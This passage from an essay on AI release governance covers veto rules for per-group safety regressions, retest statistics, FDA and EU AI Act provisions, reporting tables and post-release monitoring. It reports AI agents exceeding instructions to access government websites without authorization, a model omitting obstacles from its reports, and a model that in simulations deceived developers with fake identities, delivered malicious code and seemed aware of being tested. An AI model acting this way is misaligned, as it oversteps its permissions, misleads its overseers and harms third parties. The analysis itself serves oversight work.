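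Jain's talk of balance suggests judgment rather than the fixed standard implied by "the bar." The circumstances also mattered, because OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorization. Another failure of that kind would have been especially damaging.

OpenAI published the card for the next version, GPT-6.2, on November 17, so the wait for a successor was fairly short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 even though the model failed to mention obstacles more often, a problem similar to one of the company's reasons for stopping a release in September. The later problem may have been smaller or easier to correct with extra instructions. But the statement that NPR quotes includes no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so outsiders cannot judge from it whether OpenAI applied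 the same standard both times.

Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, agrees with the decision but objects that a private company made it alone. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models after the news, and a competitor might have released a similar model to gain an advantage. Naming a decision-maker inside the company does not remove this competitive pressure.

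### Strict vetoes and discretion

Under a strict veto, a failed test on any slice blocks the release, and nobody can overrule the result. This protects small groups from a decision-maker who is under pressure to launch. OpenAI used its discretion and chose badly when it released the GPT-4o update, but a veto based on its existing tests would not have stopped the update either. Stopping it would have required people willing to act on an impression.

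Delaying a release should therefore be easier than overriding the rule. Testers should be able to delay a release for reasons the rule didn't anticipate, but releasing a model that fails a floor should require the named person's signature and a written reason. A delay keeps people on the older model, which is less safe on average, so an objection should start an investigation with a deadline.

If a significant regression in any slice vetoes the release, false alarms at the 5% threshold would stop 64% of harmless updates with 20 slices and 99% with 100. Requiring a second failure on fresh prompts would reduce the chance of a false block with 20 slices to about 5%. But a test that detects a real regression 67% of the time would detect it twice in a row only 45% of the time, so the second test should be larger.

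Retesting also helps with non-inferiority tests, because 20 unchanged slices will rarely all pass on the first try. If each slice has an 80% chance of passing per try, allowing one retry on fresh prompts raises the chance that all 20 pass from about 1% to 44%, and allowing two raises it to 85%. But retries also raise the chance that a slice whose true loss is exactly at the margin passes by luck, from 2.5% with one try to about 7% with three. The developer has to fix the number of tries in advance, or it could keep testing a slice until it passes.

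Reserving vetoes for a short list of slices, such as minors, self-harm and weapons, also helps. A worse result on any other slice would trigger a review instead. If a version that is no worse has a 99% chance of passing each of five veto slices, about 95% of such versions would get through. The short list should not just be the largest groups, because they already dominate the average.

### Medical-device and EU rules

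The US Food and Drug Administration has issued guidance on similar decisions for medical devices that use AI. The guidance, finalized in December 2024 and reissued in August 2025, covers "predetermined change control plans." A manufacturer ordinarily needs new authorization before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With an approved plan, it can make the changes specified in the plan without asking again.

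The plan describes each change and how the manufacturer will develop and test it, and assesses the benefits and risks. The manufacturer should not go ahead with an update that misses the plan's acceptance criteria. The guidance is not legally binding, but a change outside the authorized plan may need a new application.

This partly answers Jackson's objection, because an outside agency reviews the criteria before anyone knows the results. It suits narrow updates, such as retraining a scan-reading model on images from a new scanner, but a new chatbot version changes in far more ways than a plan could list.

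The EU AI Act's most relevant provisions are in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Providers must, where appropriate, tell the organizations that use a system how well it performs for the specific groups it is meant for. They must also consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Ceross and Zhu also point to the duties to manage risks throughout a system's life (Article 9) and to monitor it systematically after it goes on the market (Article 72). As under the American approach, a system that keeps learning doesn't need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first one.

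None of these provisions sets a margin for how much worse a group's results may get. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A provider has to check which date applies to its system.

A general-purpose chatbot is usually not a high-risk system under the Act. Developers of the most capable models have separate duties concerning "systemic" risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers these models and those subject to California's frontier AI law, which addresses catastrophic risks. A rise from 10% to 14% in unsafe replies in Amharic could easily fall outside both sets of duties, so for now the developer's own rule matters most.

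### What a public report should contain

A reader should be able to repeat the decision from the published figures. For the low-resource slice of the invented upgrade, the entry could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Slice | Adults who write in low-resource languages, with a list of the languages |
| Versions compared | New version and the version it would replace, with dates |
| Prompts | 11,000, the same for both versions |
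| Unsafe replies | 1,100 old, 1,540 new |
| Flips | 990 newly unsafe, 550 newly safe |
| Change (95% interval) | +4.0 points (+3.3 to +4.7) |
| Limits set before the test | At most 12% unsafe, at most 1 point worse |
| Result | Fails both |
| Decision | Keep the old version for this slice; review in 60 days |
| Decided by | Name and position |

The report should also give results for each language separately, since one language could account for most of the loss. It should describe the grader, include how often speakers of each language agreed with it, and give results with and without safeguards outside the model. If the developer has changed the list of slices since the last release, the report should explain why and include results for the old slices once more.

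The same report should include any exception to the release rule. OpenAI came close to this in its August 2026 card, where it explained why it had accepted a worse self-harm score but set no date for publishing the follow-up.

Some details should stay private. Publishing prompts that reliably produce dangerous instructions would help attackers, and if a developer publishes its whole test set, later models may be trained on it. An outside evaluator can check the private material and publish a verdict without releasing the prompts.

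### Monitoring after release

Tests before release are a forecast, which real use or evidence from outside the company can contradict. GPT-4o's favorable results lasted about two days. GPT-6 Astra had a perfect result on OpenAI's own scope test at launch, but according to Jackson, UK AISI reported on September 28, 2026 that the model carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. The attacks included creating fake identities to deceive developers and delivering malicious code to open-source projects.

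The two tests used different scenarios, so both results could be correct. AISI also noted that the model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes its behavior in real use harder to predict. A release decision that relied on the 0% result should still be open to revision after a finding like this.

To check a slice, the developer needs to compare the new version's unsafe rate with the old version's. If a school term begins and teenagers start asking harder questions, their unsafe rate could rise with either version. Ceross and Zhu give the updated model and the unchanged original the same fresh data in each reporting period, and they don't use this data for training or for any decision about updates. A chatbot developer could similarly run both versions on a sample of new opening messages, with suitable privacy protections. The method works less well later in a conversation,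 because what the user writes next depends on which version answered. For long conversations, the developer would have to keep a small random group of users on the old version.

Complaints and ratings are useful but can't replace graded samples. People rarely complain about advice that pleases them, and someone who writes in Amharic may face a complaint form in English. A slice may have few complaints because few people in it know how to complain.

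Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A developer that tests one slice every week at the 5% threshold has about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Ceross and Zhu cite work by Chugg and colleagues on methods that control the false-alarm rate across repeated checks.

The rule should state in advance what the developer will do in response to each finding. For the invented upgrade, a confirmed rise of more than half a point for minors could automatically return them to the old version, while everyone else keeps the new one. Switching back quickly requires the old version to be ready to run, so the developer shouldn't retire it until enough results have come in from the smallest protected slice. Collecting enough results for minors would take a month at the 1% stage described earlier, but after a full release the time depends on how quickly graders can score conversations.
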